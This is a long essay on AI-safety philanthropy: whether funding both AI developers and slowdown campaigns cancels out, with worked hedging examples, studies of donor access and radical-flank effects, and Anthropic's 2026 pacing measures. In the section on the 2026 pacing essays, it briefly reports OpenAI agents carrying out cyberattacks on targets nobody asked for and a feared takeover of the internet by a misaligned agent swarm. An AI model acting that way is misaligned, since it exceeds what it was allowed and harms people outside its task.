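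A coin toss illustrates the difference between being cautious about one's own contribution and being cautious about the state of the world. If the donor does nothing, the world scores 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. A donor who is cautious about their own contribution may well choose A, since it is certain to achieve something. But A leaves the world at 20 or 10, and B leaves it at 10 or 21. Both options give an even chance of 10, but the other outcome is 21 under B and only 20 under A, so a donor who cares only about the state of the world should choose B.

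Several cautious donors can also do worse together than several bold ones. In another of the paper's examples, two donors each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. A risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both donors choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. Both donors are cautious and choose safe projects, so together they save four people and do the harm twice. Two risky projects would have saved just as many people without the harm.

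Even caution about one's own contribution doesn't support the 6/4 split on AI, because the funder's contribution is +2 or −2 whether it makes the split or the $2 million grant. To prefer the split, the funder has to judge each grant separately. It can then always point to a success, the $6 million if slowing AI was good or the $4 million if it was bad. Greaves and colleagues describe a character, Jacinta, who thinks a bit like this. She jumps into a pond to save a drowning child before Abdullah can, although he would do it better, because she wants to be the rescuer.

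### Fear of going too far

A compromise can be sensible for a funder who doesn't mind risk in general but is afraid of pushing the pace a long way in the wrong direction. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss a well-known puzzle in which a flood threatens 100 miners, who are all in one of two shafts, and the rescuer doesn't know which. Blocking the right shaft saves everybody, blocking the wrong one drowns everybody, and blocking neither lets 10 people die. Blocking neither is the right choice, even though it is certain not to be the best option in hindsight, because it saves 90 people and a guess saves 50 on average.

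But doing half of each thing isn't always the compromise. In the paper's next example, 10 giraffes are in one shaft and 20 canaries are in the other. The rescuer is torn between a theory that values all the animals equally and one that values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. If the rescuer blocks neither shaft, six giraffes and 12 canaries survive. If the rescuer uses half the bricks on each shaft, the water washes the bricks in and kills every animal, which both theories rank as the worst outcome.

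With AI, the compromise is a small push, which is cheap to fund. The case for a small push is strongest if there is an ideal pace and both overshooting and undershooting it do damage. Suppose the ideal is a ten-unit delay with 60% probability and a ten-unit speed-up with 40% probability, and that the harm is the square of the distance from the ideal. The best choice is the average of the two, 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units of delay. The expected harm is then 0.6 × 8² + 0.4 × 12² = 96, compared with 100 for no change and 160 for a ten-unit delay. The 6/4 split, with $6 million for slowing and $4 million for speeding up, produces this two-unit delay, but so does a single $2 million grant for slowing.

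This result depends on the harm growing faster than the distance. If the harm equals the distance, the full ten-unit delay is best, with an expected harm of 8 compared with 9.6 for the two-unit delay.

The split can even make extreme results more likely. The calculations so far assume that every million has a predictable effect, which is optimistic for political campaigns. Suppose instead that each side's campaign has an even chance of doing twice as much as expected or nothing, independently of the other. A $2 million campaign for slowing then delays AI by four units or not at all. The 6/4 split produces a delay of 12 units, a delay of four, no change or a speed-up of eight, each with a probability of 25%. Both options average a two-unit delay, but a funder who splits the money to avoid extremes takes on a 25% chance of speeding AI up by eight units.

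### Budgets for values that have no common scale

A funder that thinks its worldviews have no common scale can't use expected values to compare them. Coefficient instead divides its money according to how credible each worldview seems. Kaczmarek and colleagues call a strict version of this Proportionality, which says that someone who is x% confident in a moral theory should spend x% of their resources as it recommends. They find it attractive for choices like deworming pills and soup kitchens, where neither cause hinders the other, and note that Moskovitz and Tuna appear to follow something like it.

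Splitting works badly for a donor called Jane, who is torn equally between total utilitarianism, which here favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, the view that it is bad to bring people into existence. She can pay for a fertility programme that leads to two more births, a contraception programme that leads to two fewer, or bed nets. If she splits her savings between the first two, the effects on births cancel and the money is wasted. Bed nets are better than nothing under both theories but are not the best option under either, so she will never fund them if she gives half the money to each theory's top choice.

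A foundation could do the same thing with AI by appointing two managers, one who wants to slow AI development and one who wants to speed it up, and giving each $5 million. In this example, each million a manager spends on changing the pace is worth +1 by that manager's standard and −1 by the other's. A million spent on bed nets is worth 0.3 by both standards. The table shows one manager's result for each combination of choices.

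| This manager's choice | If the other pushes on pace | If the other buys nets |
|---|---|---|
| Push on pace | 0 | 6.5 |
| Buy nets | −3.5 | 3 |

Each manager does better by pushing, whatever the other does, so both push and both end up with 0 when they could have had 3 each. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma, because each person does what is best by their own standard, but together they do worse by everybody's. The outcome is worse for both managers even if their units share no common scale, because the table never compares one manager's units with the other's.

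The managers could avoid this through *moral trade*, in which people with different values make an exchange that each side considers an improvement by its own values. The philosopher Toby Ord defended such trades between people, and Kaczmarek and colleagues recommend imagining one between the theories that a single person finds plausible. They conclude that Jane should give everything to the Against Malaria Foundation.

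Trade also helps when the budgets are unequal. With $6 million for slowing and $4 million for speeding up, the result is 2 by the first manager's standard and −2 by the second's. Suppose they agree to spend $2 million on slowing and the other $8 million on nets. The pace is the same as under the original split, and the results rise to 4.4 and 0.4. Both managers gain as long as nets are worth anything to them. The foundation's board approves both budgets, so it can insist on the deal.

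*Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* (St Jules, 2020) shows that a portfolio can look good from every worldview even if no single grant in it does. Suppose one grant is worth +3 to people who hope for cures and −1 to people who fear a catastrophe, and another is worth −1 and +3. Each grant alone is bad by one group's standard, but the pair is worth +2 to both groups. No mix of grants worth (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) can do this, because whatever one group gains, the other loses.

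Nicolas Mace objected in a 2025 comment that the hedge is unnecessary if the effects can be added. In the example, the first grant adds up to +2 by itself, so a funder could make only that grant. St Jules accepted the point and replied that a hedge is probably needed only when people can't add the effects because they have no fixed exchange rate between them.

Another commenter on the essay worked through a donor's worry that people saved from malaria will eat more farmed animals. On pessimistic assumptions, one extra person lives for 60 years and keeps 10 farmed animals in existence at any time, or 600 animal-years. The commenter estimated that giving $600 to corporate hen campaigns, about a fifth of the cost of saving the life, would make up for this. That donation offsets a side effect of saving the child, whereas a grant to speed AI up, made to balance a grant for slowing it down, undoes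 the first grant's main effect.

### What a real hedge on AI would need

Medical research was a hedge against slowing AI by mistake, but a funder who is certain that AI should slow down can also hedge against failing to slow it. Suppose a $10 million campaign has an even chance of success and is worth 10 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The funder moves $2 million into preparations for fast AI, such as defences against engineered diseases, which are worth one unit per million dollars only if the campaign fails. The funder now gets 8 units if the campaign succeeds and 2 if it fails, instead of 10 or 0. The average is still 5, and the preparations don't have to speed up AI. Some donors hope that shares in AI companies will be a similar hedge, since they may gain value when AI advances quickly.

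It can also make sense to fund opposite goals at different times. A donor could pay to slow AI down until developers have reliable safety tests, and then pay to get the tested models to hospitals sooner. The second grant doesn't undo the first, because the pace before the tests and the pace after them are separate outcomes. St Jules points out that a donor needn't fund both halves of a hedge at once, because it may be possible to deal with the side effects later, which is a reason to keep some money in reserve.

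A better reason to fund both camps is to get information that changes later grants. The funder with the 60% guess could spend $1 million of its $10 million on finding out which direction is right before committing the rest. If the answer were certain, the funder could put the remaining $9 million in the right direction, which would raise the expected value from 2 to 9. If the answer had an 80% chance of being right, the expected value would be 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 9 = 5.4. Spending the $1 million raises the expected value only if the answer has more than about a 61% chance of being right.

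A pair of small grants might show the funder which direction to back. Suppose the funder gives $1 million to a developer and $1 million to a slowdown advocate. The effects on pace cancel, but the funder gets to know people in both camps and can then pick the right direction 80% of the time. The remaining $8 million is worth 4.8, more than twice as much as putting all $10 million into slowing at the start. The funder may learn the same thing from a 6/4 split, but would have no money left to act on it. The funder should also ask whether it could learn as much by hiring a good analyst.

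Coefficient Giving sees option value in working across several worldviews, and unspent money also provides that value. The funder who spends only $2 million on slowing can still use the other $8 million in either direction next year.

### Gifts to rival candidates

Political donors who give to both candidates in a race can cancel their own influence on the election and still get something for their money. If a donor gives each candidate $5,000 and the gifts help both campaigns equally, they don't change who wins. But if the winner agrees to meet donors, the donor gets a meeting whichever candidate wins.

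If that meeting is worth $50,000 to the donor, one gift has an expected profit of 0.5 × $50,000 − $5,000 = $20,000, while two gifts have a certain profit of $40,000. Giving the second $5,000 to the same candidate wouldn't help much, since it can't buy a meeting with the other one. The split is a hedge because each gift pays off under a different election result. If the donor cares only about who wins, splitting the $10,000 wastes it.

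Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donors get better access. In the summer of 2013 they worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that was asking members of the House of Representatives to co-sponsor a bill to ban a chemical. They grouped 191 offices, all of one party, into 64 blocks of similar offices, nearly all containing three, and picked one office in each block at random. CREDO told those offices that about a dozen "local campaign donors" wanted a meeting. It sent the rest the same email with the words "local constituents" instead. Everyone it planned to bring had given to a campaign, so the only difference was whether the office knew they were donors.

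| Who the office made available | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior staffer or the member | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anybody at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors weren't clearly more likely to get a meeting, but the people they met were more senior. The differences for chiefs of staff and senior staffers were unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01 for both), while the evidence for meetings with members was weaker (p = 0.07). The numbers are small, since 12.5% of the offices told about donors is eight offices and 2.4% of the others is three. Still, the researchers changed only a few words in an email, so a donor who hands over a large cheque in person might get a stronger response.

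The emails never mentioned who had received the money, which matters to a donor who is thinking of giving to both candidates. Staff may have assumed that some of it had gone to their own boss, but Kalla and Broockman think that gifts to other campaigns could also help a donor gain access. A legislator might hope for a first donation, or even court somebody who gave to her opponent in order to discourage another such gift. If so, one gift could buy access to either candidate, and the second would be as unnecessary as funding the second side of a split on AI.

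Access also doesn't guarantee influence, and too few members co-sponsored the bill during the experiment to tell whether meetings change minds. Nine did, in equal proportions in the two groups, and several of their offices had never answered the emails.

In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez used freedom of information requests to test municipalities in California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, and found no evidence of an advantage for donors. Officials must by law deal with such requests from anyone, whereas a chief of staff can turn down a meeting without giving a reason. Donors are more likely to get special treatment where officials have that much discretion.

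## Direction: is backing a frontier developer the opposite of slowing AI?

The calculations so far have mostly counted a dollar for a frontier developer as a dollar against slowing AI. Many people who worry about AI would dispute that, because they think a careful developer can lead the rest of the industry to adopt safer practices and might make it easier for governments to impose a slowdown later. If they are right, a donor who funds both a developer and a pause campaign is supporting two different aims and may have wasted very little money.

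### What a grant can change

Besides the pace of capabilities, a grant can affect safety practice inside companies, such as how thoroughly they test a model before using it. It can help a particular company lead, which matters if some companies are more careful than others. It can also change the chance of binding rules, which a company can't drop when they become expensive.

The table shows invented scores for four $10 million grants. Positive numbers mean more delay, better safety practice, a bigger lead for the most careful developer, or a better chance of binding rules.

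| Grant | Delay | Safety practice | Careful developer's lead | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General support for a careful developer | −2 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Safety research that any developer can use | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| An outside evaluator | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| A pause campaign | +2 | 0 | −1 | +2 |

General support pays for researchers and chips, so new models arrive sooner. Published safety research helps every company equally and doesn't change which one is ahead. An evaluator finds problems that a company missed and gives legislators something specific to require. The pause campaign loses a point on leadership because a careful developer is more likely than a reckless one to slow down in response.

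Of the six possible pairs, only the developer and the pause campaign work against each other. Their effects cancel completely on pace and partly on leadership, leaving a combined score of (0, 1, 1, 2). That seems a decent return, but if returns are constant, the same $20 million would buy (0, 2, 0, 2) from outside evaluators. The donor would get better safety practice and the same chance of rules, and would give up only the careful developer's lead. On these numbers, funding both camps makes sense only if a point of leadership is worth more than a point of safety practice.

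Different grantees would have different scores. A developer that lobbies against regulation would score below zero on rules, so it would work against the evaluator as well as the campaign. Safety research can also work against a pause campaign, because a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell, and the extra revenue pays for the next model.

### The race to the top

Anthropic is the main example of a developer that people have backed for safety reasons. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls its strategy a *race to the top*, in which companies compete on safety as well as capability.

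Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how this should work. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can copy. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals adopt similar practices to compete for staff. Its detailed accounts of the risks help the public oversee the industry. When somebody joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

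Amodei thinks that Anthropic, run this way, can make the total risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. The race to the top works better for the leading company, but he concedes that a company that is ahead also accelerates the field. In terms of the table, he accepts a negative score for delay and argues that the other columns make up for it.

The recruitment story is plausible, but its source has a large stake in its being true, and rivals can be interested without changing what they do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but warns that applicants who want to show they fit Anthropic's culture may praise whatever practice the company is known for, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

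Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led Open Philanthropy's research into the beliefs behind its priorities, offered a more independent-minded defence. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), published in November, he explained why he was going to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He thinks that AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic could play an important part in this, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He still thinks Anthropic is good for the world on balance, though he is less confident of this than he would like.

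Carlsmith's main reason is that a frontier developer can do some useful things much more easily than anyone else. It can study alignment (whether a model's goals match what people intend) on the most capable models, show the public how dangerous models behave, and set an example in testing. It can also switch large numbers of AI systems to safety research at the right moment. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs its contribution to racing. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

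Carlsmith points out that this thought experiment also requires imagining what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If several hundred safety researchers would otherwise work for governments, non-profits and rival developers, then without Anthropic, safety work might be weaker at one company but stronger everywhere else.

Carlsmith distinguishes *safety progress*, learning how to make powerful systems safe, from *capability restraint*, limiting or halting frontier development. He wants both. Restraint gives people time for safety research, but someone still has to do the research, and he wouldn't rely entirely on a pause long enough to make technical progress unnecessary. He also doubts that all the useful work on restraint happens outside companies. A developer that finds and shares evidence of danger, or supports the right regulation, may do more for a slowdown than another outside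 critic.

A donor can't simply use this argument. Carlsmith was deciding whether to take a job, and he thinks a person can do good even inside an institution that does harm. As a first approximation, he writes, somebody who joins an institution strengthens whatever it is already doing, but their own work may push in a better direction. Carlsmith needed only his own work to be good, but a donor who gives general support needs Anthropic as a whole to be good for the world, because the company can spend the money on chips. A grant that pays only for safety research is closer to his position, unless the company would have funded that research anyway and now has more of its own money for chips.

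He is also wary of assuming that Anthropic would do the right thing if doing so would cripple its business. He thinks there may be a point at which it should drop out of the race and focus on advocacy or public alignment research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

### Staying on good terms

Another argument for backing developers is that safety advocates need to stay on good terms with them. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, published in August 2022 and also released as a recording (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander begins by imagining a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and Greenpeace go to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might become a coal baron. AI safety was in roughly that situation, since two of the largest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. If AI could end the world and nobody yet knows how to prevent it, perhaps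 safety advocates should be as hostile to AI companies as environmentalists are to oil companies.

Alexander went on to give reasons against this. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, summarises three of them:

- A campaign in the United States would mostly slow American companies, and criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones, so more reckless developers would get there first.
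- Coordinating the whole world to avoid such a race is extremely difficult.
- Campaigning for a slowdown betrays people at the companies who are friends of the safety community, and their friendship helps to ensure that the companies take safety seriously.

If a donor funds both camps, the pause campaign may erode the goodwill that the grant to the developer was meant to build. If so, the two grants work against each other on safety practice as well as on pace, and the campaign's score for safety practice should be negative instead of 0.

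But it isn't clear that the friendship requires silence about the pace of AI development. Grace thought people had dismissed slowing AI too quickly and judged it by different standards. They would work for years on the extremely ambitious project of building a safe superintelligence, yet reject a slowdown because it would require coordinating many people. She gave many examples of valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power.

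Some of the methods on Grace's list are available mainly to insiders. Developers can agree in advance on the circumstances in which they will stop a line of research, or publish fewer results that help their rivals. This supports Carlsmith's view that companies can contribute to restraint. But a general support grant to a developer is hard to reconcile with the first method on the list, which is to avoid advancing AI by devoting your life or millions of dollars to it.

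### A faster race with a better reputation

The most direct objection to the race to the top is that a company trying to lead on safety is also racing to build more capable AI. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's progress encourages rivals both to copy its safety practices and to hurry towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. For anyone who thinks, as he does, that even the best practices are far from adequate, the safety gains don't make up for the added speed. He also notes that Amodei accepts that a company can drive the race to the top to some extent from second place. A company that believed this could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

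Whether the bargain is bad depends on how much safer the careful developer is, how likely it is to win, and how much harm the extra speed does. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley gives illustrative odds. Suppose things go well 80% of the time if the careful developer wins and 60% of the time if somebody else does. If the careful developer has an even chance of winning, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70.

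Without the careful developer, the race has one fewer strong competitor, so it goes more slowly and the others have more time for safety. Its absence makes the world better off only if the extra time raises the others' chance of a good outcome from 60% to more than 70%. If the careful developer had only a 20% chance of winning, the break-even point would fall to 64%, so a gain of just over four percentage points from slowing down would outweigh having it in the race.

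Dearnaley uses these odds to argue that Anthropic would be wrong to stop while others continue. The odds also help explain why informed people disagree about funding Anthropic. Someone who thinks every developer is about equally likely to fail has little reason to care who wins, and should care mainly about how soon someone does.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, is close to this position. She expects meaningful technical safety work only after capabilities have stopped advancing and an outside regulator has real power. She also thinks that people who join the industry to change it are quickly captured by it, and then help each other rationalise staying. She sees Anthropic's reputation for reluctance as a problem because it makes a dangerous industry look responsible and encourages job applications from people who might otherwise campaign against it.

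Anthropic's critics had become much louder by the time it listed on the stock market in November 2026. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters that day, demanding a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to build more powerful AI by themselves. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was not the voice of the AI safety community, and that many researchers he knew considered it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This is evidence that Anthropic has lost much of its support among former allies, but it doesn't show that they are right about the risk.

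Carlsmith knew that joining Anthropic might lend it legitimacy by signalling more approval than he felt, and he set out his disagreements partly to prevent this. A donor could do the same, but people tend to remember who gave the money better than the donor's reservations. Carlsmith also worried that Anthropic was attracting too much of the field's talent, which could produce groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise it.

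A $10 million grant would add too little money to change how fast Anthropic moves. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of complaints about the company that included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), and the grant would be 0.002% of that. Money mattered more in 2021, when Moskovitz was among the first investors. Any effect a grant to Anthropic has on the pace of AI today will probably come through endorsement or access, while $10 million could transform a small pause campaign. Two grants of equal size can therefore push in opposite directions without coming close to cancelling out.

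### Which way does Anthropic push the rules?

Anthropic has enough influence over policy that it could easily do more good or harm that way than through its own models. Replying to Calvin, Amodei pointed to the company's support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety. He wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, even though supporting regulation was politically risky at the time. He also cited its strong safeguards against biological weapons and its support for export controls. Mowshowitz accepts that such choices required substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

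Calvin's complaints go the other way. Anthropic had removed promises to slow down or stop on its own from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. It had also shared a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill had some good provisions but wasn't clearly better than no bill. Amodei defended the policy change as necessary flexibility and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better.

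A month later, Amodei took a stronger position on state laws. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him saying a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. If Anthropic lobbies for that, its score on rules should be positive. But the company's position had changed noticeably within weeks, so a donor can't assume the score will stay positive. An evaluator or a campaign group may also be wrong about policy, but it has no product whose release a strict law could block.

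### The pacing essays of 2026

In September 2026 Amodei came out in favour of slowing down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

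He still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. Models then couldn't deceive people or carry out attacks in any significant way, so there wasn't much to learn by studying them. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Now that current models reveal so much about what can go wrong, he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

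If this is correct, whether funding a developer is the opposite of funding a slowdown depends partly on timing. A donor could have helped a careful developer reach the frontier early on, when extra time was worth little, and paid for a slowdown later, once there were models worth studying. But that assumes the early money didn't bring the dangerous period forward, and Amodei himself says that being ahead accelerates the field. People who wanted a pause in 2023 can also reply that governments need years to write rules and negotiate treaties, so the extra time would have been useful even if researchers learned nothing from the models.

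Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators get the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Outside evaluators could make a later slowdown more feasible, because companies won't trust an agreement to slow down unless someone can check whether their rivals are keeping it. This is the best example of a developer doing something that a pause campaign needs but can't do itself.

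Two days after the essay appeared, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some of the world's other largest AI companies had joined the call. Anthropic also endorsed an open letter in which employees of frontier developers asked for the ability to pace AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei and several other co-founders among those who signed. Alexander had worried that agitating for a slowdown would alienate friends at the companies, but by 2026 many of those friends were calling for one too.

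A company gives up very little by joining a call, however. The November essay gave a better test, because it announced that Anthropic had delayed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. No incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

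A six-week delay to pretraining may be substantial for Anthropic's commercial position, but it has much less effect on the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and favours an international slowdown, modelled the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. That is only about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Research and development continue during the delay, and the company can apply whatever it learns when pretraining starts.

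One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic was delaying anything, or had just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false statement this public would probably provoke a whistleblower. Neither offered direct evidence. Even if the whole delay is real, it offsets only 2 or 3 days of whatever acceleration Anthropic has caused since 2021.

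Anthropic's other measures might matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei wants a law that would impose a longer wait, initially of 60 to 90 days, on every frontier developer. Lifland gives estimates for both:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
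| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research speeds up | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for each improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

These are medians from wide distributions, and the forecasters call their assumptions about the longer wait generous, but the difference is still large. If Anthropic's lobbying raised the chance of such a law by five percentage points, the expected delay to automated AI research would be 0.05 × 60 = 3 days, about as much as the pretraining delay achieves for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's main contribution to slowing AI, if it makes one, will probably come through legislation, so its behaviour over the draft bill matters more than six weeks of pretraining.

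Amodei and the slowdown advocates also want different amounts of slowing. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. It thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. A grant that strengthens Anthropic's position in Washington may therefore help a campaign for waiting periods and hurt a campaign for a halt, so it is useful for a donor to know which of the two a slowdown advocate is running.

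### Can opposed groups help each other?

The proof in the section on cancellation assumed that each side's effect depends only on its own spending. Social movements may be an exception. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its *radical flank*. The radical flank effect is positive when extremists make moderates look reasonable or frighten opponents into dealing with the moderates, and negative when they discredit the whole movement. Elmore expects a positive effect in AI. She argues that pause campaigns shift what the public considers reasonable, which helps weaker safety measures even if a full pause never happens.

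In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), the sociologist Herbert Haines looked for such effects in the American civil rights movement. He compared seven organisations' income from outside supporters between 1957 and 1970. As parts of the movement became more radical, white supporters gave moderate organisations more money. Groups that turned to Black Power, such as the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, lost outside support. Haines concluded that the overall effect on the moderates was positive. But he had no comparison movement without a radical flank, and other events of the 1960s could have made white donors more generous.

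Experiments avoid that problem. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. In each experiment, participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied the description of another group in the same movement. Participants supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property. The moderates seemed less radical in comparison, and participants identified with them more.

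Radical tactics helped the moderates, but a radical agenda did not have the same effect. This makes the result harder to apply to PauseAI US, which makes a radical demand but rejects illegal and disruptive protest. A lawful march for a worldwide halt may not make a testing law look more moderate.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, a disruptive protest group, blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Support for the much more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The whole country had heard about the protests, so the study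 had no unexposed comparison group, and other news that week may explain part of the change.

Radical tactics can also reduce support for a movement and its cause. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on protests that blocked highways or vandalised property. In all six, participants supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics, and in five they also supported its cause less. This is consistent with the later experiments, because the group that blocks the road can lose supporters while a more moderate group gains them. But a donor who funds the radical group has to count both effects.

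Omar Wasow found an even larger backlash in *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near non-violent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. Violent protests had the opposite effect. Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics, to estimate that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, which he thinks probably decided the election.

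None of these studies compares two groups as far apart as a pause campaign and a frontier developer. Friends of the Earth is an environmental group, not an oil company, whereas a frontier developer builds the technology that a pause campaign wants to stop. In AI, the closest equivalents of the moderate groups are outside evaluators and organisations that lobby for testing laws, and even they might not gain if the public sees them as part of the industry. The outcomes also differ. Three more supporters in every hundred people may help Friends of the Earth raise money, but passing a law that makes companies wait 60 days would take much more.

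The donor might not welcome a benefit to the developer. If protesters made Anthropic look like the sensible middle ground between a halt and an uncontrolled race, it might find it easier to hire researchers and attract customers, and some of the money given to slow AI down would end up speeding it up. There is little sign so far that protest has changed what Anthropic does. In September, Amodei gave faster progress and OpenAI's swarm of agents as his reasons for pacing, not public pressure.

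The two sides could help each other. Suppose $10 million for a pause campaign raises the chance of a 60-day waiting period by 6 percentage points, and so does $10 million for a developer that lobbies for it. Funding both might raise the chance by 20 points, because the campaign creates demand for the rule and the developer persuades legislators that it is workable. If $20 million for either one alone would add only 10 points, splitting the money doubles the effect. But an outside evaluator may be just as good at persuading them, and it doesn't spend the rest of its budget building the next model. A donor who wants this kind of cooperation should try pairing the campaign with an evaluator before paying a frontier developer to fill that role.

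## The 2017 OpenAI grant as a test case

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy paid OpenAI, a frontier developer, in the hope of influencing it. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered $10 million a year in general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Through his seat on the board, Karnofsky shared oversight of OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director.

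People have argued about the grant ever since, often without knowing how large it was by OpenAI's standards or what Karnofsky did with his board seat. OpenAI's tax filings help a lot with the first question, and testimony from a 2026 trial helps a little with the second.

### What Open Philanthropy hoped to get

Open Philanthropy thought supporting OpenAI was probably good in itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership, particularly the chance to shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations trying to build *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It expected these organisations to become essential places for safety research and to have a say in policy once transformative AI seemed near. It also thought they could make worries about AI more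 respectable.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage research on alignment, careful study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

Open Philanthropy expected readers to wonder why it was giving OpenAI so much more than other groups working on AI risk. It explained that it was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations working only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and thought that working closely with OpenAI would help it respond to whatever happened.

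Karnofsky had published his case for worldview diversification the year before, but Open Philanthropy didn't use it to justify this grant. All the reasons it gave serve the single aim of reducing the risks of advanced AI. It also didn't discuss whether $30 million might bring those risks closer by speeding OpenAI up. It came closest when it discussed an old disagreement about openness. OpenAI had launched with a promise to distribute AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents and misuse. But that disagreement is about who should have powerful AI, and people who agree on that can still disagree about how fast to develop it.

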